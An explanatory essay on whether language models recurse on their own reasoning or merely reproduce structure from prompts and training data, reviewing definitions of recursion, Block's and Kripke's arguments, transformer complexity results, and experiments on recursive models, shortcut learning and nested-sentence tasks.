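# Do language models recurse on their own reasoning, or reproduce structure they were given?

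## What it means to recurse on one's own reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by continuing text. Recursion, in mathematics and computer science, means solving a problem by applying the same procedure to a smaller part of it. When someone shows a model a layered or self-referring structure, the model can restate it faithfully and will often add a layer on request. Some users conclude that the chatbot recurses on its own thoughts. A more ordinary explanation is that it rewords material from the prompt and from the text it learned from.

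A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each forward pass, the input runs once through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer works on the numbers it receives from the one before, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is. Software then picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the network again, repeating until the text is finished. This loop is called autoregressive generation. A standard model carries nothing from one pass to the next except what could be recomputed from the text so far.

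A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long one, largely by rewarding chains that end in correct answers. The chain lets a model spread a computation over thousands of forward passes, because later passes can use the partial results that earlier ones wrote down. A model's "own reasoning" therefore most naturally means this chain, although the network also computes much that it never writes down.

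### Three uses of "recurse"

The strict sense comes from programming, and the usual illustration is the factorial. The factorial of n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One can define it by two clauses: 1! is 1, and for larger n, n! is n times (n−1)!. A computer that follows this definition to find 3! goes through these stages:

```
factorial(3)
3 × factorial(2)
3 × (2 × factorial(1))
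3 × (2 × 1)
3 × 2
6
```

MIT CSAIL's *a recursive process* observes that the expression in the same trace grows and then shrinks. The machine cannot multiply by 3 until factorial(2) returns a value, so it has to store that multiplication for later. A larger n means more suspended multiplications, which the machine keeps in a stack, a memory from which the last item in is the first one out. Recursion in the strict sense requires both that a procedure call itself on a smaller problem and that the result return to the larger, suspended problem.

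The Source Academy edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* compares this with another way of computing the same number. The second method keeps a running product and a counter, both starting at 1. It repeatedly multiplies the product by the counter and raises the counter by one, stopping when the counter passes n. One could interrupt the process halfway and restart it from only the product, the counter and n. This is iteration, which repeats an operation on its own last output and has no suspended larger problem to return to. Both methods perform the same multiplications in the same order, so a list of the partial products does not reveal which one ran. The wording of the rule doesn't reliably reveal it either, because a procedure can call itself and still run as iteration if no work remains after the call, which programmers call tail recursion.

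Cognitive scientists and linguists often use "recursion" more loosely. *Recursive music elucidates neural mechanisms*, a brain-imaging paper, calls a process recursive when a function's output becomes its next input, as in counting, where each whole number is the previous one plus 1. *Recursion beyond language* uses the same example and adds that this sort of recursion does not by itself create hierarchies. In linguistics, the blog essay *Minimalist Syntax and the Many Faces of Recursion* (2026) distinguishes seven concepts that are called recursion or are closely related to it. Its author reads Noam Chomsky as usually meaning that an operation can apply to its own earlier products. Merge, which joins two expressions into a larger one in Chomsky's theory, does not call itself.

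Every text an autoregressive language model writes is recursive in the loose sense, whether it is a proof or a page of the letter "a", because the model generates it by feeding its output back in as input. So is text written by repeatedly accepting a phone keyboard's suggested next word. The loose sense therefore can't distinguish models that recurse on their reasoning from those that don't. The loop makes earlier text available to later passes, and the disagreement is over whether those passes use it.

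In the colloquial sense, a text is recursive if it talks about itself. A model could write "I am watching myself watch my own thoughts" after exposure to a few similar sentences. The sentence has nested grammar, but this doesn't show whether the process behind it held one problem open while solving another. In *On recursion*, Watumull, Hauser and colleagues (2014) similarly criticize research on human language. They argue that recursion is a property of the procedure, and that it is a fallacy to equate it with embedded clauses in the output.

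Strict recursion doesn't require a hidden mechanism, because a chain of thought can serve as the stack. The model writes that it needs one value before it can finish computing another, works out the first, and returns to the second. Researchers have also built models that call themselves on a subproblem and receive the result.

### Reproduction, extension and four tests

Reproduction is restating or rewording a structure that the prompt or the training data already contains. Extension is adding a level, case or consequence that follows from the structure and that nobody supplied. The two can be hard to tell apart. A model that puts "Dan suspects that" in front of "Ann thinks that Ben knows that Cara lied" has added a level, but ordinary English provides the template, and the model infers nothing from the new level. It would be harder to say how Dan should treat Ben if Dan's suspicion is right,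 because the answer depends on the levels underneath.

Four tests help to sort such cases. They are working criteria for the question at hand and not an established battery.

- Dependence: does a later step change in the right way when someone changes an earlier result?
- Self-application: does the model apply the same operation to something it produced itself?
- Depth: does the model go correctly beyond the number of levels in its examples or its training?
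- Initiation: does the model begin the extension without the prompt or the surrounding software asking for it?

Recursion requires both dependence and self-application. A recursive computation of 3! depends on the value that factorial(2) returns, so changing that value changes the answer. A written reasoning step that has almost no effect on the model's answer is called decorative, and a chain of such steps is not reasoning about earlier reasoning, even if it is worded that way. Self-application means that the model operates on a result of its own, which it has not yet done if it has only doubled a number from the prompt. Iteration also meets both conditions, since a loop that computes a factorial gets each running product from the one before. To show recursion in the strict sense, an experimenter would also have to show that the model suspends a larger problem while it solves a smaller one,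 then resumes the larger one where it stopped, with the right operation still to perform.

A system that fails at the ninth level of recursion may still have been recursing at the third. A program with little memory for its stack crashes at some depth, but it was recursing until then. Watumull and colleagues describe a machine that computes the digits of π but has room to write only two of them. Its procedure still determines the third digit, and the machine would write it if given more tape. Success at great depth, however, is evidence of a general procedure, because it makes a memorised list less likely, as well as many shortcuts, which are simpler rules that give right answers on familiar cases without the intended computation.

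A recursive process does not have to start itself. A factorial program is recursive even though it runs only when someone calls it. A prompt is a similar call, so the fact that a user asked for the extra layer does not by itself rule out recursion. It does matter who makes the inner calls. A model makes them itself if a user asks once for 5! and the model sets up 4!, 3! and the rest. If the user types "now go one level deeper" five times, the user is making them. A scaffold, meaning software around a model that feeds it prompts, stores its output or lets it call itself, may do the same. In those cases any recursion belongs to the whole arrangement of model and person, or model and software. A perfectly recursive system could fail the initiation test, which measures spontaneity and so is relevant to claims about what chatbots do when left alone.

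### A planted error

An example shows how the dependence test works and where it is hard to apply. Let f(0) = 1 and f(n) = 2f(n−1) + 1, so the values from f(0) to f(4) are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. Someone who starts from f(4), sets it aside to find f(3), and continues down to f(0) before working back up is recursing in the strict sense, while someone who writes the list from left to right is iterating.

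Suppose a model's prompt gives the rule "double the last number and add one", and the model has written 1, 3, 7. An experimenter replaces the 7 with an 8 and lets the model continue. If the model computes each value from the previous one in the text, it will write 17 and then 35. The step to 17 shows dependence, because 17 follows from the planted 8. The step to 35 also shows self-application, because the model produced the 17 itself. If the model is instead recalling the familiar series of powers of two minus one, it will write 15 and then 31.

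However, a model could also write 15, 31 for other reasons. It might have noticed the error, gone back to the rule and corrected the value, arguably reasoning about its earlier work better than the model that wrote 17. Or it might have used the direct formula f(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which gives the right value for every n without using earlier values. The planted number can also mislead, because 1, 3, 8 begins the series of every second Fibonacci number, and a model that matched the digits and ignored the rule might write 21, 55.

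Better experimental design removes some of this ambiguity. With f(0) = 3 and f(n) = 7f(n−1) + 4, the values are 3, 25, 179, 1257, which a model is unlikely to have seen as a series. If the experimenter changes 179 to 180, a model that uses the written value will write 1264, while one that writes 1257 has probably recomputed something. The experimenter can also tell the model to take every written line as correct, or check whether it remarks that a line is wrong. Even then, the experimenter is inferring the model's process from its output.

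### Why correct output does not settle it

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine searches for the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the person answers, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing behind it.

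Philosophers have contested the conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. But the argument holds for recursion without any judgement about intelligence, because recursion is a kind of process. A table with the entry "f(4) is 31" gives the right answer without recursing.

Another of Block's examples is closer to what happens in conversations with chatbots. A man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. His play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his own skill at chess. A chatbot that restates a user's layered structure in new words is doing the same kind of thing, and the more elaborate the user's structure was, the more impressive the response will be.

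An obvious objection is that the table is too large to exist. Block estimates that there are roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of only 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Block answers that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a fair answer for his purpose, but which process an existing model runs is an empirical question, and a model cannot contain a table that does not fit into it. However, size rules out a table only for open-ended conversation. A table of the first twenty values of f needs twenty entries, and many tests of recursion are about that small.

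Testing a model on new cases can help show whether it computes answers or looks them up. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) notes that a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12, and he cites an experiment on the board game Othello as evidence that some models do more than look up stored answers. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves, leaving out a quarter of the tree of possible games. On games drawn from the whole tree, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. A table of the games it had seen could not have produced that result. Yetman considers such results highly suggestive but not proof. He also discusses a looser kind of table, which matches a new input to the most similar stored item. For example, a translation program with no entry for "kitty" could use the entry for "kitten" and print *chaton*. Yetman still counts this as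 a form of representation, but it remains an alternative explanation to recursion, since a model could handle a four-layered structure by its similarity to three-layered ones.

Suppose that tables of both kinds are ruled out and the model follows some rule. Its answers still don't determine which rule. The classic argument for this comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* retells it with an example in which you have never added a number larger than 57 and are now asked for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum you have done fits both addition and quus. The series above has the same problem, because a fourth-degree polynomial also runs through 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, but its next value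 is 61, where f gives 63.

Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact about you, past or present, makes it true that you meant addition by "plus", and even a complete map of a network's workings would not satisfy him. A tester of models needs only the weaker part of his argument, that any finite set of answers fits many rules.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They gave models a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit, with a carry, and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. At five digits, Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, got 90 of 100 sums right, but it wrote the states correctly in only 24 of those 90. At 35 digits it got 39 sums right. The paper describes the procedure as recursive, but it is tail-recursive, so the experiment measured iteration.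 A faulty list of states doesn't prove that the model reached a correct sum without following a rule, because it may have added in its own way and filled in the states badly. But the result does show that a correct sum is poor evidence that the model followed the procedure it was given.

Success on new cases is still informative, because each case eliminates the rules that give a different answer for it. Asking for f(5) rules out the polynomial, and using a rule invented this morning rules out most recall. The remaining rivals have to agree with the intended rule on more and more cases, so they become more contrived. Kripke's argument also applies to people, yet nobody denies on that basis that people can add. Barman and colleagues see a difference between the two, since other speakers keep correcting a person while a model under test faces a fixed set of questions. That may be a reason to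 keep asking models new questions, but their answers would still count as evidence.

How strongly a new test case supports the claim that a model follows a rule depends on where the case lies relative to the training data. A rule that stops applying at 57 looks absurd for a person, but it is a realistic possibility for a network, because the training data contain a longest sum or a deepest nesting. In a further set of addition experiments by Barman and colleagues, accuracy stayed near the ceiling up to the longest numbers each model had trained on and collapsed beyond them. They take a sudden collapse as a sign that the model never had the rule, because they expect a true rule-follower to get worse gradually. Suddenness alone doesn't show this, since a recursive program that runs out of memory also fails all at once. The location of the collapse, at the edge of the training data, is stronger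 evidence. After ten correct answers inside that edge, a hundred more may add little, and a few well beyond it can count for more than all of them.

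## What transformers can compute, and what they learn from recursive examples

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks in which an operation called attention lets each position in a text draw on information from earlier positions. Theorists have answered much of the mathematical question of whether a transformer could carry out a recursive computation. Researchers need experiments to find out whether training on recursive examples leads a transformer to do so. They often use small models trained from scratch, so that they know exactly which cases the model has seen.

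### How many steps fit into one pass

A computation is serial if each step needs the result of the step before. In a forward pass, only the layers run one after another, and each layer does a great deal of work in parallel. A model with 48 layers therefore does 48 rounds of parallel work for each token, however deeply nested the expression in the prompt is.

Theorists describe precisely what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the longest path through the circuit has a fixed length and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and bounded numerical precision can solve only problems in this class in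 a single pass (recounted in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*).

This limit applies only to problems that have no shallow solution, and some recursively defined problems do have one. The series 1, 3, 7, 15, for example, can be defined recursively but also has a direct formula. The limit does not imply that a model can handle one level of nesting per layer. Complexity theorists expect that evaluating arbitrarily nested true-or-false formulas lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

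Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit, because each later pass takes the partial results through all the layers again. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) bounds the gain, drawing on Merrill and Sabharwal's work. Let S be the number of tokens that fit into the model's context, the text it can read at once. A model that writes its steps can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about S steps, but none that needs much more than S² steps. With no cap on the length of the text, it can solve any computable problem.

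Designers can also add serial steps without adding text. Looped transformers reuse the same block of layers several times, which increases their effective depth, as the online guide *Primers • Recursive Transformers* explains. Six layers run eight times give an effective depth of 48. But if the designer fixes the number of loops in advance, the depth of a pass is still bounded. Only a number of loops that grows with the problem would remove that bound. At least in its design, the loop is also iteration rather than recursion in the strict sense.

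### Calls and returns

The recursive model that Yang and colleagues propose is closer to the factorial program. It is an ordinary language model with two added operations, call and return. When the model writes a question between two call markers, software pauses the current text and opens a new context that contains only the question. The same model works on the question there and can make further calls. When it writes an answer between two return markers, the software discards that context and appends the answer to the paused text, and the model continues from there. This is recursion in the strict sense, but the model and its scaffold carry it out together, because the software keeps the stack.

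The main theorem bounds the context a recursive model needs. Let n be the input length and S(n) any function at least as large as n. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in 2^O(S(n)) steps, a recursive model can solve it with no context longer than O(S(n)) tokens, where O means up to a constant factor. A standard model that writes everything into one text would need an exponentially longer context for the same problems.

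One of the two proofs rewrites the run of a Turing machine as a set of recursive functions. The machine's state at step t follows from its state at step t − 1. To find what a given memory cell holds at step t, the model can call itself with questions about step t − 1, and so on back to step 0, where the answer is in the input. Each context needs room only for the input and the numbers that identify a step and a cell. Those numbers are short even if the run is long, since twenty binary digits are enough to number a million steps.

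The theorem guarantees only that the context stays small. The stack may become exponentially deep, and the system may solve the same subproblem many times unless it stores the answers it has already found. Recursion also doesn't shorten the input that a call has to read, so it does not by itself help a model find one sentence in a very long document. If the stack cannot exceed some fixed number of levels, the recursive model can do no more than a model that periodically summarises its text and deletes the original.

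A proof of this kind uses an idealised transformer whose weights are chosen to simulate a Turing machine. It shows that such weights exist, not that training will find them. An ordinary model with unlimited room to write also has the capacity to run any program, including every recursive one, even while it is repeating a phrase from its training data. The theorems therefore refute the claim that transformers cannot recurse, but they provide no evidence that any particular chatbot does.

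Yang and colleagues also trained models on recursive examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, to solve satisfiability puzzles by backtracking. These puzzles ask whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. In each context, the model either answers yes or no, or calls itself with one more variable filled in. If that branch fails, the parent context tries the opposite value. The model got 98 per cent of easy puzzles right, 95 per cent of medium ones, and 64 per cent of hard ones, which had more conditions and were left out of training. Guessing would get 50 per cent. GPT-4o scored 48.8 per cent on the hard puzzles, but it hadn't been trained for this task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion.

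In their second experiment, the researchers trained small transformers of the same size on the searches that an exact solver makes to decide who wins a position in 4 × 4 Go. One, the recursive model, used calls and returns, and another wrote the whole search as a single chain of thought. On new positions similar to those in training, the recursive model reproduced the solver's search in 91.8 per cent of cases and the chain-of-thought model in 73.4 per cent. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, the figures were 38.5 and 1.0 per cent.

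The Go experiment also illustrates that a correct answer reveals little about the reasoning behind it. On the familiar kind of position, every model named the right winner at least 96.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers counted an answer only if the model's written search was a valid proof of it, the recursive model still scored 96.9 per cent, but the chain-of-thought model dropped to 81.6 per cent because many of its correct answers came from searches that did not support them.

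### One computation, two views

Isolating the context might help simply because shorter texts are easier to process. A follow-up by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, asks whether it also changes which rule a model learns. Their task is to evaluate nested expressions in which all numbers are taken modulo 10, so that only the last digit counts. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the calls and returns run as follows:

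```
add(square(double(2)), 1)     calls square(double(2))
    square(double(2))         calls double(2)
        double(2)             returns 4
    square(4)                 returns 6
add(6, 1)                     returns 7
```

The square of 4 is 16, which becomes 6. Each indented level is a separate context, or frame. While the model works on double(2), it suspends both the squaring and the addition.

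The researchers trained two transformers on runs like this one. The isolated-context model sees only the current frame. When it is about to square, it sees the question square(double(2)) and the returned 4, but not that the result will go into an addition. The full-trace model sees everything written so far, as a chatbot does when it continues its own chain of thought. Both have to predict the same next tokens, so they differ only in their input.

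Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the full trace can identify the current frame, ignore the rest and then apply the same rule as the isolated-context model. This takes a fixed number of additional layers and at most a constant multiple of the parameters. So if the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, reading the full trace should do little harm to performance. The experiments supported this. With training sets ranging from 100 expressions to several hundred thousand, the isolated-context model learned from fewer examples, but the full-trace model caught up and both became nearly perfect.

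A learner can fit its training examples and still fail on cases unlike them. Many rules can fit the same examples, and Yang and colleagues assume that a learner picks the one with the shortest description. In their example, the learner should accept a string of 0s and 1s if it consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. It has seen every string of up to four symbols, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings, which is a small version of Block's table of conversations, fits the data perfectly and may take less space to describe than the general rule. If it does, the learner will pick the list and wrongly reject 000111.

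A full trace allows more such shortcuts than a single frame, because values, lengths and positions from elsewhere in the computation may happen to predict the answer. Suppose a model relies on a rule for full traces that fits all the training examples and has a shorter description than any rule that fits them from the isolated frames alone. Yang and colleagues prove that the training data then contain at least one subproblem that the model solves correctly within its original trace but incorrectly when that subproblem appears by itself.

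The proof is by contradiction. If removing the surroundings never changed the rule's answer to a training subproblem, the rule would still fit every example when given only isolated frames. It would then be a rule for isolated frames that is shorter than the shortest such rule, which is impossible.

The assumption that the learner picks the shortest rule is an idealisation of training, so a trained network may not have found a rule that meets the condition. The condition also fails if the training data present every subproblem both by itself and inside longer traces. Any rule that fits such data must get the isolated versions right, so the theorem no longer applies.

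### Longer and deeper than the training data

To see what trained networks do, Yang and colleagues gave both models the same six-layer design, with about 10 million parameters. They trained the models only on expressions whose full trace was at most 595 tokens long, until each solved at least 99 per cent of new expressions within that limit. They then tested both models on longer expressions. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

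| Trace length as a multiple of the training limit | Isolated contexts | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

The full-trace model already made many mistakes on traces less than a quarter over the limit, and at twice the limit it was about as accurate as guessing a digit. The isolated-context model declined noticeably only on the longest traces. Some of those contained frames longer than any in training, where the longest was 115 tokens. Excluding traces with such frames raised the model's accuracy in the last row from 76.4 to 85.0 per cent.

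The way the models encode position is a simpler explanation for at least part of the full-trace model's collapse. Both models used learned absolute positions, with a separate trained vector for each token position. The full-trace model had never trained on long traces, so it had no useful vectors for their later positions. The isolated-context model restarts its position count in every frame, so it seldom reaches a position it has not trained on. The length test therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned a shortcut from one that has learned the right rule but can't track positions beyond about 600 tokens.

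In a second test, the training data included stacks of up to ten levels. Both models were again nearly perfect within that limit. Beyond it, the full-trace model got steadily worse as the stack deepened, while the isolated-context model stayed accurate. No frame in this test was longer than those in training, so the isolated-context model had to process more frames, but no harder ones. The software stores the suspended frames, so at any depth the model handles only the current one. Its success at twelve levels therefore mostly shows that it can repeat familiar steps more times.

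The deep stacks may also be easier to handle than they appear. The written expressions nest at most three deep, and much of the additional depth comes from tail-recursive functions. When a tail-recursive call returns, the waiting frame does little except pass the value up. A stack of twelve different pending operations would be a harder test of whether a model can resume a suspended problem.

### Planted shortcuts

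The strongest evidence that the full-trace model learned the wrong rule comes from a third experiment, in which Yang and colleagues deliberately planted shortcuts. In one version, every training expression had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a nested expression with value z. The researchers chose Y so that the final answer always equaled z. For example, if z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which becomes 1, so they set Y to 2 to make the sum 3. A model could get every training example right either by doing the squarings and the addition or by copying z from earlier in the trace.

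The isolated-context model could not copy z, because z never appears in the frame that produces the final answer. It could not work backwards from the squared value either, since 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice modulo 10.

At test time the researchers picked Y at random. With z equal to 3 and Y equal to 5, the right answer is 6, and copying z gives 3. The isolated-context model got 87.3 per cent of the test expressions right. The full-trace model got 7.0 per cent right and answered z in 92.7 per cent of cases. Both models had scored 100 per cent on new expressions of the same kind as those in training.

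To print z so reliably, the full-trace model must usually have evaluated Z correctly first, so its answer did depend on an earlier result of its own. Changing that result would have changed the final answer, but in the wrong way, because the squarings and the addition played no part in it, whatever the model wrote for them. The model would therefore have failed the dependence test. An experimenter who checked only whether the answer changed might wrongly conclude that the model was passing values up through the levels.

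Another version used a shortcut unrelated to arithmetic. The models had to say whether a sum was even, and in training, whether the last token of the trace fell on an even or an odd position always predicted the answer. When the researchers reversed this relationship, the full-trace model was right 9.7 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the isolated-context model was right 99.7 per cent of the time.

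Across all six versions, the full-trace model got at most 14.7 per cent of answers right, and between 69.7 and 99.3 per cent of its answers matched the planted shortcut. The isolated-context model got at least 86.0 per cent right. Untrained positions are a poor explanation for the full-trace model's errors, because they would not be expected to produce the shortcut's answer so consistently. However, each shortcut held without exception in the training data. The experiment therefore shows which rule this model learns when the data fit both the shortcut and the correct rule, and real training data would often include some cases in which the shortcut fails.

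### Nesting without written steps

The models in those experiments wrote out their work. Zhiyuan He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, studied small models based on GPT-2 that had to give the answer with no intermediate text. The models evaluated logical expressions that put each operator after the values it applies to. For example, 01\*1+ means (0 AND 1) OR 1, which equals 1.

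The study separates length, the number of operators, from depth, the number of levels in the tree of subexpressions. If each operator needs the result of the one before, an expression is as deep as it is long, while an expression with many independent parts can be long and shallow. In one experiment, the training expressions had at most five operators. On test expressions four levels deep, accuracy fell from 100 per cent at five operators to 66 per cent at eight, then fluctuated without a clear trend. At seven levels, it was about 50 per cent whatever the length, no better than guessing. The correlation between depth and accuracy averaged −0.92 for expressions of the same length, compared with −0.21 between length and accuracy for expressions of the same depth.

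He attributes the failure to the architecture, arguing that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting, but one of the study's own results counts against this. If layers were the limit, an eight-layer model should handle deeper expressions than a four-layer model. Yet when He trained such models on expressions at most five levels deep and tested them on expressions up to ten levels deep, their accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. The number of layers must limit depth at some point, since each pass has a fixed number of rounds. But these models failed at the edge of their training data however many layers they had, which suggests that what they had learned did not extend beyond it. He cites a similar finding from early work on this question. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) found that transformers trained on recursive problems often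 learned shortcut algorithms that failed on edge cases.

He's remedy was to let the models work in rounds. One network marks the subexpressions that are ready to evaluate, a second replaces each with its value, and software feeds the shortened expression back in until only a value is left. On true-or-false logic nested twelve levels deep, this pipeline got 66.7 per cent right, compared with 51.8 per cent for a model that answered directly. The loop alone was not enough, since accuracy dropped to nearly zero by eight levels when He had a single network rewrite the whole expression in each round and errors carried over from one round to the next. The pipeline is iterative, although the shrinking expression still contains the pending operations, much as a written stack would.

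### Searching for a number

Zhang and colleagues also set out to show that nesting requires layers. They trained 54 transformers from scratch on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as adding 2, 3 and 5 to reach 10. The models learned from written searches that included dead ends and backtracking. Some searches followed one branch as far as possible before trying another, others explored the branches side by side, and some training sets mixed the two. To backtrack, a model has to find the most recent unfinished branch in the text and resume it, which is the core of recursion in the strict sense.

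The paper derives a minimum error rate for search trees that are too deep for the number of layers. The derivation assumes that a fixed number of layers can resolve only a limited depth of nesting in one pass, which is close to what the paper sets out to explain. The proof that a full-trace transformer can find its current frame casts doubt on this assumption, because its construction tracks open calls at any depth with a fixed number of layers. That construction relies on an idealised form of attention, so it doesn't show that a trained model would do the same.

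The results on Countdown do not show the limit either. The best models with 12, 24 and 48 layers had accuracies within one percentage point of each other. All 54 models stayed below a calculated ceiling, but the researchers had fitted that ceiling to the same models. A cap of 512 tokens on each search also lowered accuracy. Within that cap, the program that generated the training searches solved fewer than half of the test puzzles, and most of the models solved more. Those models had evidently not just copied its searches, but their higher scores could come from good guesses about where to look or from better backtracking.

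The way a model represents positions made a clearer difference. Half of the models used absolute positions, and half used rotary position embedding, in which attention depends on the distance between two tokens rather than their places in the text. In 25 of 27 matched pairs, the rotary model solved more puzzles. The researchers also interrupted one large absolute-position model mid-search and shifted its position numbers by 16 or 64. Its success rate fell from about 53 per cent to about 13 per cent, although the text had not changed. The same shift did not affect the results of a smaller rotary model. This makes it more likely that untrained positions contributed to the full-trace model's collapse on expressions longer than 595 tokens. It would be useful to repeat the full-trace experiment with rotary positions.

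### From small models to large ones

Training a model only on one researcher's nested expressions does not favour the general rule over a shortcut that works equally well on them. A large language model has also been trained on textbooks, program code and worked exercises, where the same subproblem appears alone and in many different surroundings. Shortcuts that work in one kind of text often fail in another, so training on varied text tends to favour rules that don't depend on the surroundings. This variety also prevents the condition of the shortcut theorem from being met, though how far it does so for any existing model is unknown. The same text also provides more worked examples for the model to recall.

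Training methods also differ, since the small models learned to imitate complete traces of a single procedure, while developers of reasoning models reward correct final answers. A model trained on that reward may learn ways to check and correct its steps that were not in any imitated trace. It may also learn to reach the answer without the steps. The failures in He's study come from models that had to answer without writing anything, which is not how people use a reasoning model on a hard problem. Separate calls seem to help larger pretrained models too, since Zhang and colleagues found that eight of them did much better on nested tool calls when each call handled one level.

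The finding that carries over most safely to large models is that correct answers alone don't show that a model is carrying out the full computation. The full-trace model scored 100 per cent on new expressions while following a rule that ignored most of the computation, and only a test in which that rule no longer reliably predicted the answer exposed it. The experimenters could design that test because they had written the training data and knew exactly which regularities it contained. Nobody outside a large model's developer, and perhaps nobody inside, knows how deep the nesting in its training data goes or which accidental regularities accompany it. When a large model handles six levels of nesting correctly, it is therefore hard to say whether six is beyond its training data or well within it.

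## Large models given a recursive structure in the prompt

To test a large pretrained model, researchers write new sentences, rules or functions and ask the model to continue, analyse or execute them. The prompt always contains a recursive structure or asks for one, so these tests can't fully show whether a model would start recursing on its own. They can still show whether it recurses to more levels than the prompt contains and whether it works with its own results.

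### Adding layers to sentences

Dąbkowski and Beguš (2023) ran an early study of this kind, *Large Language Models and (Non-)Linguistic Recursion*, on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and its predecessor GPT-3.5. They use "recursion" in the linguists' sense of embedding a phrase in another phrase of the same type. They asked the models to define recursion, look for it in eleven sentences, add two more layers to each recursive sentence, draw syntax trees, write recursive code and make recursive pictures.

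GPT-4 classified all eleven sentences correctly, whereas GPT-3.5 missed two of the six recursive ones. GPT-4 also extended "Mark said that Jolene said hi" by two more speakers, which only requires repeating "said that". It also handled centre embedding, a harder case in which one clause sits in the middle of another, expanding "a girl" to "a girl that a dog followed" and then to "a girl that a dog that a cat chased followed". The verbs have to come in the reverse order of their subjects, like items coming off a stack.

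Such sentences are very rare, and Dąbkowski and Beguš take GPT-4's success as a sign that it had learned grammatical structure and not just which words tend to occur together. But GPT-4 had already written "a girl that a dog followed", and it only had to insert "that a cat chased" after "a dog" to produce the longer phrase. The same kind of insertion after "a cat" would add the next layer, and this works at any depth, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. The result therefore doesn't show that the model kept track of the unfinished clauses.

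When the researchers repeated their prompts, GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes. It once extended "Martha's dog's tail" to "Martha's dog's fluffy tail", adding an adjective where the task called for another possessor. When the researchers asked whether the reply contained any mistakes, GPT-4 changed the phrase to "Martha's neighbor's dog's tail". It also twice improved a faulty syntax tree after they asked whether it was correct. This comes closer to self-application than the other tasks, because the model revised something it had written. However, the researchers prompted each revision, and they do not report how often the same question would lead GPT-4 to change a correct answer.

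One of the successes in the paper contains an error that the paper doesn't mention. Asked for code that mirrors recursion in natural language, GPT-4 wrote a function that puts a name and "said that" in front of a message and calls itself with the depth reduced by one. For the names Alice, Bob and Charlie and a depth of 3, GPT-4 gave the output as "Alice said that Bob said that Charlie said that he didn't take the cake." But the function picks each name by the current depth, which gives Alice at depth 3, Charlie at depth 2 and Bob at depth 1, so running it would put Charlie before Bob. GPT-4's stated order matches an example sentence at the beginning of its reply. The function is recursive in the strict sense, but GPT-4 seems to have repeated the example instead of working out what the function returns.

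The pictures are weak evidence too. GPT-4 often drew the Sierpiński triangle, a standard example of a recursive figure, which it had probably memorised, according to the paper. The model also described one of its own drawings, a rectangle with smaller rectangles sticking out of it, as a large X with a smaller X inside.

The paper concludes that GPT-4 "may be the first LLM capable of general recursive reasoning". It answers the objection that the training data include linguistics textbooks by arguing that people also have to learn about recursion explicitly. This is a good reply to the claim that an ability doesn't count if the model was taught it. But it doesn't show whether GPT-4 learned a general procedure or a set of sentence patterns, and either could solve most of the tasks.

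Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023, revised 2025) ran a more controlled test in *Large linguistic models*. They wrote 30 new recursive sentences and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Each model had to say whether the sentence was recursive, name the type of recursion, draw a tree and add another layer of recursion. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers, and the majority decided.

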